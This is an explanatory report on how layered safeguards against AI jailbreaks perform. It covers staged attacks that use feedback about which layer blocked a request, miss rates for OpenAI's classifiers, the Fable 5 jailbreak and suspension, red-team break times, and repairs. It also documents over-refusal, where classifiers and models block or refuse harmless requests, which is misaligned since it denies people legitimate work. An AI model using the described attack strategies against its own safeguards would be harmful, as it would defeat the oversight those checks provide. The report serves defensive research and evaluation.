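The staged attack relied on knowing which layer had blocked each failed attempt, which can greatly reduce the number of tries needed. Suppose an attacker is trying variations against three layers, and one variation in 100 gets past each. Without knowing which layer blocked an attempt, the attacker has to get past all three at once, which takes a million tries on average if the layers are independent. An attacker who does know can find a way past one layer, keep that part and move on to the next, which takes about 300 tries if the parts still work when combined.

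Developers should avoid revealing which layer blocked a request. McKenzie and colleagues recommend giving every rejection the same format and response time, because an unusually fast refusal could reveal that the input filter stopped the request before the model began to answer. They also advise companies not to use publicly available models as filters, since attackers can practise on a copy. The drawback of uniform rejections is that innocent users get less help in working out why the system blocked their request.

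Hiding this information does not remove the danger. The researchers developed the attack on one pipeline and used it on another without any feedback from the second, and it still succeeded 33% of the time. They built both pipelines from fairly small open models, without the extensive filter training that Anthropic uses, so the rates may not apply to commercial systems. But they also let their filters block up to 15% of harmless requests, far more than a commercial service could accept.

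### OpenAI's layers for GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, is a well-documented example of a commercial model with layered defences. The main layers use different evidence and act at different times.

| Layer | Evidence it uses | What it does | Reported performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The conversation | The model declines the request | Sol avoided unsafe answers to 94.3% of severe biology test requests |
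| Activation classifiers, on Sol and Terra | The model's internal activations | Pause an answer while a separate check examines it | No separate figure |
| Topic classifier, then safety reasoner | Prompts and answers, plus activations on Sol and Terra | Block high-risk answers | Caught 94.8% of biology examples and 80.6% of cybersecurity examples |
| Account enforcement | A user's record over time | Adds monitoring, tightens blocking, or suspends or bans the account | No figure |

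OpenAI trains its biology refusals and its classifiers separately, which is a sensible way to address shared errors, but it does not report how often both layers fail on the same request. Multiplying the miss rates for biology refusals (5.7%) and monitoring (5.2%) gives an estimate of 0.3% of dangerous requests getting past both. This estimate is unreliable because the two rates come from different test sets and the layers may still share errors.

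The pause in the second row could also help an attacker, who might infer from it that the activation classifiers had reacted. McKenzie and colleagues advise developers to hide this kind of signal.

The topic classifier passes the conversations it flags to the safety reasoner, so an attack gets through if either one misses it. If each independently caught 97% of attacks, the pair would catch about 94%. OpenAI reduces the risk of a miss on Sol and Terra by running two kinds of topic classifier and sending a conversation to the reasoner if either classifier flags it.

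The monitoring system has two chances to catch an attack, since it can flag either the user's prompt or the model's answer. OpenAI reports a detection rate for each and a higher overall rate. If "overall" means that the system flagged at least one of the two, these rates show how often it missed both.

| Subject | Prompts missed | Answers missed | Both missed, if independent | Overall misses reported |
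|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 12.3% | 10.3% | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| Cybersecurity | 25.1% | 20.2% | 5.1% | 19.4% |

The earlier formula gives a correlation of about 0.39 for biology and 0.82 for cybersecurity. Checking the prompt as well as the answer reduced cybersecurity misses by less than one percentage point. This is not very surprising, since the same system judges both and the examples were difficult, but it means the two checks together provide much less protection than you would expect from their separate figures.

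OpenAI also tested its defences together. The universal jailbreak from its automated search succeeded on 83.0% of the cybersecurity tasks without blocking, and on 10.0% when OpenAI first tried it against the full system. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards until that jailbreak succeeded on none, although outside testers later found others. The initial drop is good evidence that the later layers can stop much of what gets past refusal training.

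Account enforcement relies heavily on the monitors, because an account usually comes under review after they flag it. If the monitors missed 19.4% of harmful cybersecurity requests and each miss were independent, someone who made five such requests would have only a 0.03% chance of avoiding every flag. But a universal jailbreak that gets one request past the monitors will probably get the next one past them too. The account may then go unnoticed unless OpenAI's separate search for patterns across conversations finds it.

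## What do stronger defences cost ordinary users?

Stronger defences burden ordinary users mainly by blocking harmless requests, since the extra computing they need is now small. Harmful requests are so rare that even an accurate filter blocks many more harmless requests than harmful ones. Most people seldom notice, but biologists, security engineers and others whose work resembles misuse can find a model much less useful.

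### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful, and a filter blocks 95% of harmful requests and 0.05% of harmless ones. In every 100,000 requests it blocks about 50 harmless ones and, on average, 0.95 harmful ones. That is roughly 50 harmless requests stopped for each harmful one. The general formula is:

harmful share of blocked requests = *h* × *c* ÷ (*h* × *c* + (1 − *h*) × *f*)

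Here *h* is the harmful share of all requests, *c* the share of harmful requests the filter catches, and *f* the share of harmless requests it blocks. In the example, 1.9% of blocked requests are harmful. Catching every harmful request would raise this only to 2.0%, because the filter would still block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. For half of all blocked requests to be harmful, the filter could block only about one harmless request in 105,000. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, 66% of the requests blocked by the original filter would be harmful.

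Such a filter can still be worth having. About 50 wrongful blocks are easy to justify if they come with stopping a request about nerve agents, but hard to justify if the filter only stops an insult.

An average false-positive rate of 0.05% also doesn't show which users are affected most. If all the false positives fall on the 2% of requests that concern biology, the filter blocks 2.5% of those, and a biologist who sends 40 a day has an average of one blocked every day. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in a PhD-level test, and their uneven results suggest that false positives are closer to this pattern than to an even spread.

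### What a stricter threshold adds

The hypothetical classifier from the start of the report had three settings. The table shows how each would perform on traffic in which one request in 100,000 is harmful.

| Block when the score exceeds | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless blocked per harmful caught | Extra harmless blocked per extra harmful caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
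| 0.8 | 70% | 0.02% | 29 | – |
| 0.5 | 90% | 0.2% | 222 | 900 |
| 0.2 | 98% | 2% | 2,041 | 22,500 |

The last column is more useful to a developer choosing a setting, because the average in the column before it greatly understates how much the final step affects ordinary users. Refusal training can have the same problem. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion retrained GPT-3.5 Turbo, stopping the last successful past-tense attacks more than tripled its refusals of borderline harmless requests.

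### How researchers measure over-refusal

Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests. XSTest, an early test for it, has 450 prompts. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest*, the test pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous with similar unsafe ones. A typical harmless prompt would be a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Without the unsafe prompts, a model that answered everything would get full marks. The lab lists results for 81 models and marks the test as saturated, so it no longer helps much in telling good models apart.

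OR-Bench is far larger, with about 80,000 prompts. One part contains sensitive but harmless requests that models tend to refuse, and the other contains toxic requests. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* tests 26 models on a sample of 150 prompts from each part. It detects refusals by searching for standard phrases, so an evasive answer that avoids those phrases would count as help.

Newer tests still measure both kinds of error. Scale AI ranks models on its FORTRESS test by how much harmful content they produce, and lists each model's over-refusal score beside its rank. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines five tests, including versions of FORTRESS and OR-Bench. The index averages how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones, giving more weight to the refusals.

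A single combined score can hide differences in what users experience. If an average gives refusals of harmful requests double weight, a model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones scores 92.7, the same as a model that refuses 90% and answers 98%. Yet the first model refuses ten times as many harmless requests. The index also covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. This is a reasonable starting point, but it leaves out the dual-use work where over-refusal does the most damage.

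### A trade-off measured on 33 models

In *AlcaTRAz*, Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026) measured how a very simple defence affects both jailbreaks and ordinary use. The defence inserts punctuation marks at chosen points in every prompt before the model reads it. The marks disrupt the exact wording or formatting that many jailbreaks depend on, while an ordinary question keeps its meaning. A program chose the marks and their positions by starting with 50 random sets of rules, then keeping and recombining the best over 105 generations.

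The researchers tested the result on 33 open models, using 1,120 harmful requests both in plain form and under 22 kinds of jailbreak. A grader model scored each answer from 0 to 10 for how fully it complied with the request. The researchers also asked the models 1,120 ordinary questions from Quora.

| Defence | Average score, harmful requests | Harmful requests scoring 8 to 10 | Average score, harmless questions |
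|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.65 | 49.8% | 8.62 |
| AlcaTRAz | 4.48 | 26.9% | 8.35 |
| RA-LLM, which drops random parts of the prompt | 5.52 | 52.7% | 8.28 |
| Goal Prioritization, which adds instructions to put safety first | 5.98 | 54.8% | 5.70 |
| Llama Guard, a guard model | 1.30 | 6.0% | 1.10 |

AlcaTRAz cut the share of answers in the top band by almost half and lowered the harmless score by 0.27 points. Leaving 3% of the questions unanswered would lower the score by the same amount. That share is small for an experiment, but it is about 60 times the 0.05% of real traffic that Anthropic's newest classifiers refused.

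To compare defences, Reš and colleagues add the fall in the harmful score to the change in the harmless one. From the averages in the table, AlcaTRAz gets 2.17 − 0.27 = 1.90 and Llama Guard gets 5.35 − 7.52 = −2.17. This gives a point of safety and a point of helpfulness equal weight. If a point of safety counted for more than about 2.3 points of helpfulness, Llama Guard would score higher, even though it left almost no ordinary questions answered. The Llama Guard figure is also doubtful. The researchers warn that it may reflect their thresholds and setup, and other teams have run versions of Llama Guard with far fewer false positives.

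The small loss on harmless questions is also limited evidence, because Quora questions are short and mostly far from any dangerous subject. The researchers did not run XSTest or OR-Bench, or test programming, where stray punctuation could easily change what a request means. The attacks were fixed in advance, so an attacker who adapted to the punctuation might succeed much more than 26.9% of the time.

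### Fable 5's safety margin

Claude Fable 5 is the clearest commercial example of the trade-off. Anthropic released it on June 9, 2026, along with Mythos 5, a less restricted form for a small number of trusted partners doing defensive security work. Anthropic sorts requests about cybersecurity into four groups.

| Group | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
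| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's defences by breaking in, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, apart from some false positives |

Fable 5's classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless. This safety margin is unusually wide and covers much of the third group and a little of the fourth, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

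Blocks in the second group are a separate burden on users. A bank can lawfully hire a security firm to break into its network, but Anthropic intends to block the firm's requests, so Anthropic would not count those blocks as errors. A developer's own false-positive rate can therefore understate how much legitimate work its filters stop.

Anthropic makes blocks less disruptive by sending a blocked request to a less capable model, initially Claude Opus 4.8, and telling the user. For many tasks, this is much better than a refusal. At launch, the company said that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no such switch, so up to one in 20 did, although some of those switches were presumably justified.

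Fable 5 applies other safeguards without notifying the user. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of measures against the development of competing models, which make the model less effective instead of switching to another one. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Though that share is small, affected users may trust the weakened answer, whereas after a visible block they could reword the request or go elsewhere.

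### The suspension of June 2026

Three days after the release, the US government applied export controls to both models. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards, and the model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. According to eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts* (2026), Amazon's chief executive raised the matter with the White House.

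The order barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using the models. That would have included Anthropic's own foreign employees (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government feared that hostile actors could use a jailbreak to reach the capabilities that the safeguards blocked. This was a serious concern because Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic says finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Officials also learned of a bypass within days of the release and had good reason to wonder how much further it could go.

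Anthropic replied that the reported technique had exposed nothing special. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The company described the behaviour as routine defensive work that fell inside the safety margin.

Dozens of security leaders signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. According to eWeek, they argued that the jailbreak also applied to other models, and that it was dangerous to take away such a useful defensive tool while America's adversaries were advancing rapidly. Some export control specialists also doubted that the government had the legal authority to impose the restrictions in that form.

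The comparison with weaker models is strong evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what else the technique might have unlocked. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The researchers' view carries more weight than Anthropic's own, although Anthropic is the one reporting it.

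On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and the model returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests.

As part of the settlement, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic doesn't say how much more often. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had complained about excessive blocking before the suspension.

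If Anthropic is right about the technique, blocking it did little for security and interrupted programmers more often. In return, they regained access to the model after 19 days without it. Losing the model was far worse for them than any classifier setting would have been.

### Redrawing the line in biology

Fable 5's biology restrictions were even broader. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed access for everyone by weeks or months. Harmful and beneficial work can be very hard to tell apart in biology. For example, scientists developing captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

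In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should block, described harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. With the new version, Fable 5 passed about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model in the company's tests. People asking about symptoms or laboratory results should notice the difference most. The classifier still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic concedes that the model isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

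A better classifier, unlike a looser threshold, can reduce false positives without letting more harmful requests through. Anthropic checked that the new version would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it did not publish catch rates for the old and new versions. Some of the 85% reduction could therefore have come from missing more harmful requests.

### Grading how serious a jailbreak is

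The Fable 5 dispute lasted as long as it did partly because there was no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic doubts that any model can be made immune to jailbreaks, so it expects more and needs to decide which ones justify a fix that inconveniences other users. In early July it published a draft scale, written with help from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, that scores cybersecurity jailbreaks on four factors.

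| Factor | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

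The sum gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Assessors may raise the calculated level, for instance if the developer can't fix the problem quickly, but may not lower it.

Capability gain depends on what attackers can already do elsewhere. SecurityBrief New Zealand cites Anthropic's example of Log4Shell, a famous flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before its disclosure in December 2021 would have been severe. The same output today would score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. Going by Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the technique it describes would probably also be a CJS-0.

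This is a sensible way to measure what one jailbreak adds, and it gives developers a reason to stop blocking tasks that have become commonplace. But it could also lower standards. If every company uses its rivals' models as the baseline, a dangerous ability scores zero as soon as one widely available model fails to block it. The developer of the jailbroken model also has an interest in a low score, so someone else should check the comparison.

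Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the draft to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank software flaws. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had since proposed a similar rating based on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match Anthropic's first three factors. The forum's members share an interest in such a scale because all of them name advanced cyber threats as a key risk in their safety frameworks, according to the forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

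A scale is only useful if people report what they find. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* praises the channel Anthropic opened for Fable 5, which lets anyone submit a jailbreak without a confidentiality agreement and tell other affected companies about it. But the channel doesn't pay for submissions and covers only cybersecurity. Most AI companies leave jailbreaks out of their disclosure programmes.

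### Letting vetted users through

Developers can also ease the trade-off by checking who users are. Suppose 30 of the 50 harmless requests blocked in the first example come from professionals. If the developer vets all of them and exempts them from the filter, 20 wrongful blocks remain, or about 21 for each harmful request stopped. The filter is no more accurate, but it now applies mostly to people who have less need for the content it blocks.

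Mythos 5 and OpenAI's programme for security teams both work on this principle. Anthropic has since opened a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives life science professionals access to several Claude models with looser restrictions on biology. This addresses the main gap left by the August update, at least for those who qualify.

Vetting favours people with an employer who can vouch for them. A student, a freelance security tester or a small laboratory abroad may have just as good a reason to ask but much less evidence of it. In the summer of 2026, Mythos 5 was available only to selected American organisations, and The Decoder said it was unclear whether the EU would be included. Identity checks also take time and may not establish the relevant fact, as Anthropic found in June when it could not determine its users' nationality.

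Credentials do not prove good intentions either. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes, and their scientists may be highly qualified. Anthropic also warns that sophisticated actors can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research.

Someone who steals a vetted account doesn't need a jailbreak. If a programme admitted 10,000 people and thieves took over one account in 1,000 each year, ten intruders a year would get access to the less restricted model. Developers therefore still have to monitor the users they trust, which reduces those users' privacy. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, partly to look for attacks spread over many requests.

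## How long do deployed systems hold out, and do repairs last?

Expert testers with inside information have usually broken even well-defended commercial systems within hours. Developers then block the jailbreaks they learn about. These repairs seem to last against the same attacks and close variations, but testers keep finding new attacks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may be harder to break than its predecessors, but its system card includes no jailbreak tests by the government team that broke GPT-5.6 in every round.

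### From ten minutes to seven hours

By December 2025, testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The jailbroken answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

The report compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to break the first and more than seven hours to break the second, about 40 times as long. Once found, the two attacks worked about equally well. AISI does not name either system.

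The expert broke the first system with a publicly known vulnerability but had to invent a new jailbreak for the second. Some of the increase in time may therefore come from the second developer having fixed vulnerabilities that were already public. The first system might have lasted much longer than ten minutes if its developer had done the same.

Seven hours is still a short time. At $520 an hour, the rough price worked out earlier from Anthropic's bounty, that much expert work would cost about $3,600, and the "novice" in Clymer and colleagues' safety case has a budget of almost $30,000. AISI expects a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack, but a novice might be able to hire an expert or copy a published jailbreak. The institute also cautions that these tests measured whether the model complied, not whether a novice could have used the answers.

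### Why some systems fall much sooner

The 40-fold increase comes from biological misuse, one of the subjects that companies defend most heavily. AISI found much less progress on other subjects, and its experts usually found models much easier to jailbreak there, partly because some of the extra monitors cover only one subject. A subject with few harmless uses is also easier to defend, since a strict filter blocks fewer harmless requests. Even within a protected subject, some systems answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak.

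Companies' defences differ just as widely. Some recent systems fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours to break. AISI attributes most of this gap to how much effort a company puts into building and testing its defences, and to which of its systems it chooses to protect most strongly. A claim that a company's safeguards "take experts hours to break" may therefore be true of only one model and one subject.

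AISI found a very weak relationship between models' capability, measured by their scores on a set of PhD-level science questions, and their resistance to attacks from a public competition on the security of AI agents. Differences in science scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (*R*² = 0.097). Greater capability can even help an attacker, for instance if the model understands a language or code that a weaker monitor cannot read.

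In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production filters resisted only 5.8% of a fixed set of high-risk biology jailbreaks. GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model that scored lower than Sol on all four of OpenAI's main tests of biological ability, resisted 73.8%. The comparison exaggerates Luna's advantage, because OpenAI built the set from attacks on earlier GPT models. OpenAI also warns that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse even legitimate requests. Even so, a gap this large suggests that a model's training affects its resistance to jailbreaks far more than its ability does.

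### Hours again for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

In 2026, published AISI results began to name the models tested. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026), the institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the model's cybersecurity safeguards. It worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent over many turns.

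The seven-hour result came from a biology test, so this does not mean that defences had stopped improving since then. But the stakes had risen. In a separate AISI test of its abilities, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The attack would have taken a human expert an estimated 20 hours.

OpenAI updated the safeguards several times after AISI's report, but a configuration problem in the version it gave AISI prevented the institute from checking whether the final repair worked. OpenAI therefore had no outside confirmation that it had fixed the jailbreak AISI found. It reports that the launch version blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its other outside testing, which is good evidence that it had fixed those.

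In several rounds of testing for GPT-5.6, released in July, AISI reported jailbreaks, OpenAI strengthened the system, and AISI attacked it again. OpenAI estimated that the new cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits, without any apparent loss of performance on public tests of offensive hacking.

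AISI's testers had the grey-box access described earlier. They could read the safety reasoner's chain of thought to see what a disguise needed to change, then check the classifiers' labels to see whether each change had worked. They also had the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, so they knew where the boundary lay between permitted and forbidden help. An equally skilled outsider without this access would probably need much longer, though nobody has measured the difference.

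Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked GPT-5.6 for more than a month, with similar information. OpenAI says it fixed everything they found before launch. It also worked to reproduce and fix the jailbreaks that AISI had reported, but AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones. That expectation was reasonable, since AISI had found new jailbreaks in repaired versions over several rounds.

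### Did GPT-6 Astra hold out longer?

Four private organisations also tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and this time found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to get the model to do things the policy forbids without making it perform worse. For cybersecurity, the testers screened each technique on a small part of ExploitBench, which tests how well a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, then used the full test to measure any loss of ability. They received feedback on which stages of the defence had blocked them.

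This is encouraging, but they may still have found ways to get forbidden answers, since a technique that worked but made the model much worse at hacking might not have counted. The criteria also seem to have become stricter, which could explain some of the improvement between the two models. For GPT-5.6, a technique initially qualified as universal if it produced forbidden output on several examples, and OpenAI used the longer tests afterwards to decide which findings mattered most.

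OpenAI's testers, who could read Astra's chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies, did find new jailbreaks that obtained help with developing exploits, and the company then added protections against them. Its system card lists safeguard tests by the four private organisations and by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, but none by AISI. Without tests of both models by the same team under similar conditions, it is hard to say how much longer Astra would last than GPT-5.6.

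SecureBio tested Astra on dangerous and harmless biology questions. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it failed to refuse about half as many. But it also refused 4.7% of the harmless requests, up from 1% for Sol. SecureBio counted any response that did not substantively address the question as a refusal, and noted in its earlier assessment of Sol that the answers models did give varied widely in risk. The results are useful evidence about ordinary requests, but they do not show how many hours a determined attacker would need to get past the refusals.

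### A lapse in GPT-6.2 Astra

A defence that worked in one version of a model can be missing from the next. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test in which the model should refuse to help someone evade the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. With the separate biology classifiers switched off, earlier pre-release models had refused every request. An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%.

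In some cases the model replaced the dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one but still helped with the evasion. This reduced the direct risk, but SecureBio points out that a user might be able to apply the same advice to the dangerous sequence.

SecureBio received access on October 26 and reported preliminary findings on October 30. OpenAI supplied updated versions on November 6, and the one with its classifiers off refused every request in the test. In the versions with full production safeguards, the classifiers had blocked every request throughout. An ordinary user would therefore have had to get past the classifiers to benefit from the lapse. It could have mattered more to someone who had a jailbreak for them, or a trusted account on which OpenAI had disabled them.

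The organisation that had found the problem confirmed this quick repair, but it used the same benchmark, so its result is weaker evidence about differently worded requests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the model's system card, relays a related admission by OpenAI that it had adjusted the refusal boundaries of both GPT-6.2 models for high-risk requests after their resistance to jailbreaks got worse. Developers therefore need to repeat their tests whenever they train a new version, even if they haven't changed the filters.

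In a December result reported in AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), both models broke into a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted weakness, after AISI had disabled their cyber safeguards. This shows how much ability a successful jailbreak might release, but not how hard one would be to find.

### How a developer repairs a jailbreak

A repair begins when the developer reproduces the attack on the current system to confirm that it works and find out which layers failed. The developer then changes one or more of those layers, often by retraining a classifier on examples of the attack. Finally, testers try the original attack again, along with variations on it. They also try older jailbreaks, to check whether the repair has reopened an earlier hole, and harmless requests, to check whether it has made the system too strict.

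A child got a quiz app to name Mongolia's capital by asking for a story about a traveller reading a station sign. The publisher could block stories about stations, but the child might then ask for one in which a pilot reads the name on a map. A better repair would use many stories in which a character reveals an answer, along with harmless travel stories so that the app doesn't refuse those too.

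In *Rapid Response*, Peng and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of repair when the defender had seen only one example of each jailbreak strategy. A language model generated many similar attacks from each example, and the researchers used these to retrain a classifier that checked users' requests. Their best method reduced the success rate of the known strategies by a factor of more than 240. For altered attacks that were not in the training data, it reduced the success rate by a factor of more than 15.

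Suppose a jailbreak worked on 48% of attempts. A 240-fold reduction would bring that down to 0.2%, and a 15-fold reduction to 3.2%. Even the smaller reduction is a large improvement against an attacker who tries once. But if each attempt had an independent 3.2% chance of working, an attacker who tried 20 times would have about a 48% chance of succeeding at least once. The altered attacks also came from a fixed benchmark, so the results are weak evidence of how the repaired classifier would perform against an attacker who studies it and adapts.

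That study is now two years old, but newer results follow the same pattern. After the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic's new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but that figure covers only a known attack. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, neither previously reported cyber jailbreaks nor systematic variations of established attacks produced a working exploit that counted on ExploitBench. A separate search for different methods found new jailbreaks.

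This is the best available evidence that repairs can last into the next model and work against more than the exact prompt reported. But it comes from OpenAI's own testing, and Astra had also received new refusal training, so the older repairs may not fully explain the result.

### How much time does a repair buy?

The value of a repair depends on how many other jailbreaks remain. Suppose a system has *N* techniques that work, all equally easy to find, and a repair removes *k* of them. The average time an expert needs to find the next one is then:

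time after the repair = time before × *N* ÷ (*N* − *k*)

The table uses an invented system with 20 working techniques, where an expert takes an average of six hours to find the first.

| Techniques removed by the repair | Techniques left | Average time to find the next one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 6.3 hours |
| 10 | 10 | 12 hours |
| 15 | 5 | 24 hours |
| 19 | 1 | 120 hours |

Blocking only the reported technique barely delays attackers if many others work. A broad repair can delay them much longer, even though the system can still be broken. AISI repeatedly succeeded against GPT-5.6 within hours, as you would expect if many techniques remained and each round of repairs removed only a few.

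In practice, some techniques are easier to find than others. Testers will tend to find the easiest ones first, so each repair should help more than the formula predicts. But testers also learn about the system with every round, which makes their next search faster. The published results don't give the hours for each round of testing on GPT-5.6, so outsiders can't tell which effect was stronger.

The speed of repairs also matters. If a weapons project needs a model's help for 60 days, and the developer detects and repairs each jailbreak after five days, the attacker needs 12 jailbreaks in succession. If each takes seven hours to find, the attacker needs 84 hours of expert work instead of seven, and every new search brings another risk of a ban. Anthropic expects a novice's weapons project to last weeks or months, so repairs within days could seriously disrupt it.

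They would do much less against an automated computer attack that finishes in an afternoon, because the jailbreak has to last only that long and the developer may not learn of it until the attack is over. OpenAI's round-the-clock rapid-response programme shortens the delay after someone reports or detects a jailbreak, but not the time before anyone notices it.

### Jailbreaks that nobody reports or repairs

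A developer can fix only the jailbreaks it knows about. Private testers report their findings directly, and bounties give other people a reason to report a jailbreak instead of selling it, publishing it or keeping it to themselves. Only a report gives the developer a chance to fix the jailbreak before others start using it.

The cybersecurity industry has long encouraged people to report software flaws responsibly. In September 2025, AISI published work with the National Cyber Security Centre on how far the industry's methods could carry over to AI safeguards. One difference is that a software patch can often remove the faulty line of code, whereas retraining a classifier only makes it more likely to recognise an attack. Confirming that the original prompt no longer works therefore shows less than confirming that a software patch works.

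Disclosure doesn't guarantee a repair. Some public jailbreaks still worked in AISI's tests, and anyone could find them by searching, including people who couldn't have discovered a jailbreak themselves. As AI Frontiers complained, most AI companies leave jailbreaks out of their disclosure programmes, so an outsider who finds one may have no obvious way to report it.

Fixing public jailbreaks is probably the cheapest improvement a poorly defended company can make. It would force casual users to do more than copy a prompt from the internet, though it would not stop AISI's experts for long.

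### Models that anyone can download

None of these defences works for a model whose weights are public. The developer of a hosted model can add a new filter and protect every user the same day, but someone running a private copy can leave the filter out. AISI notes that removing the model's trained refusals is also cheap.

The developer also cannot recall old copies of a large open-weight model. Releasing a better-defended version protects people who want the protection, but an attacker can keep using the older copy. Similarly, if the quiz app were a downloadable file, a child who kept the first version could go on using the station-sign story forever, even after the publisher released a version that resists it.

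In AISI's tests, experts broke open-weight models much faster than well-defended hosted ones. The open-weight models held out about as long as hosted models from less careful companies, or as better-defended models did on less protected subjects. A weakly defended hosted model may therefore be no harder to misuse today than an open one, but its developer can still improve the defences. Hosted models can lose some of this advantage if the developer lets customers train them further or use them without some of the usual safeguards.

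One possible defence for open models is to remove certain harmful material from their training data. AISI describes early evidence that this can stop a model from learning harmful abilities while preserving useful ones. If that works, an attacker who removes the model's refusals would gain much less. It remains unclear how precisely developers can filter the data, especially in dual-use subjects such as cybersecurity.

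Open models also limit how long a hosted model's defences matter. In December 2025, AISI estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If a hosted model gained a dangerous ability in January, an open model might offer the same ability between May and September, even if the hosted model's safeguards held perfectly. AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". During the delay, software companies could fix vulnerabilities and governments could prepare, if they knew which ability was coming.

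## Why is complete elimination thought to be out of reach?

Researchers have proved that certain kinds of defence cannot stop every jailbreak, but real systems only partly meet the assumptions of those proofs. The proofs and some practical difficulties together make a perfect defence for a general-purpose chatbot look very unlikely. The proofs do not rule one out for a much narrower system, and they are little help in estimating how much work a jailbreak takes.

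Someone who calls jailbreaks unavoidable could mean that no defence has held so far, that no test can prove a defence will hold, or that no defence could ever hold. The record supports the first claim, since skilled attackers have beaten nearly every defence they seriously targeted. But developers may not have found the right design yet, so the other two claims need separate arguments.

### Can a test prove that a defence will hold?

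Suppose testers draw 300,000 attacks at random from a large collection and the system blocks them all. They can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about one in 100,000 attacks from that collection (3 ÷ 300,000). But a real attacker doesn't choose attacks at random and may use one that isn't in the collection.

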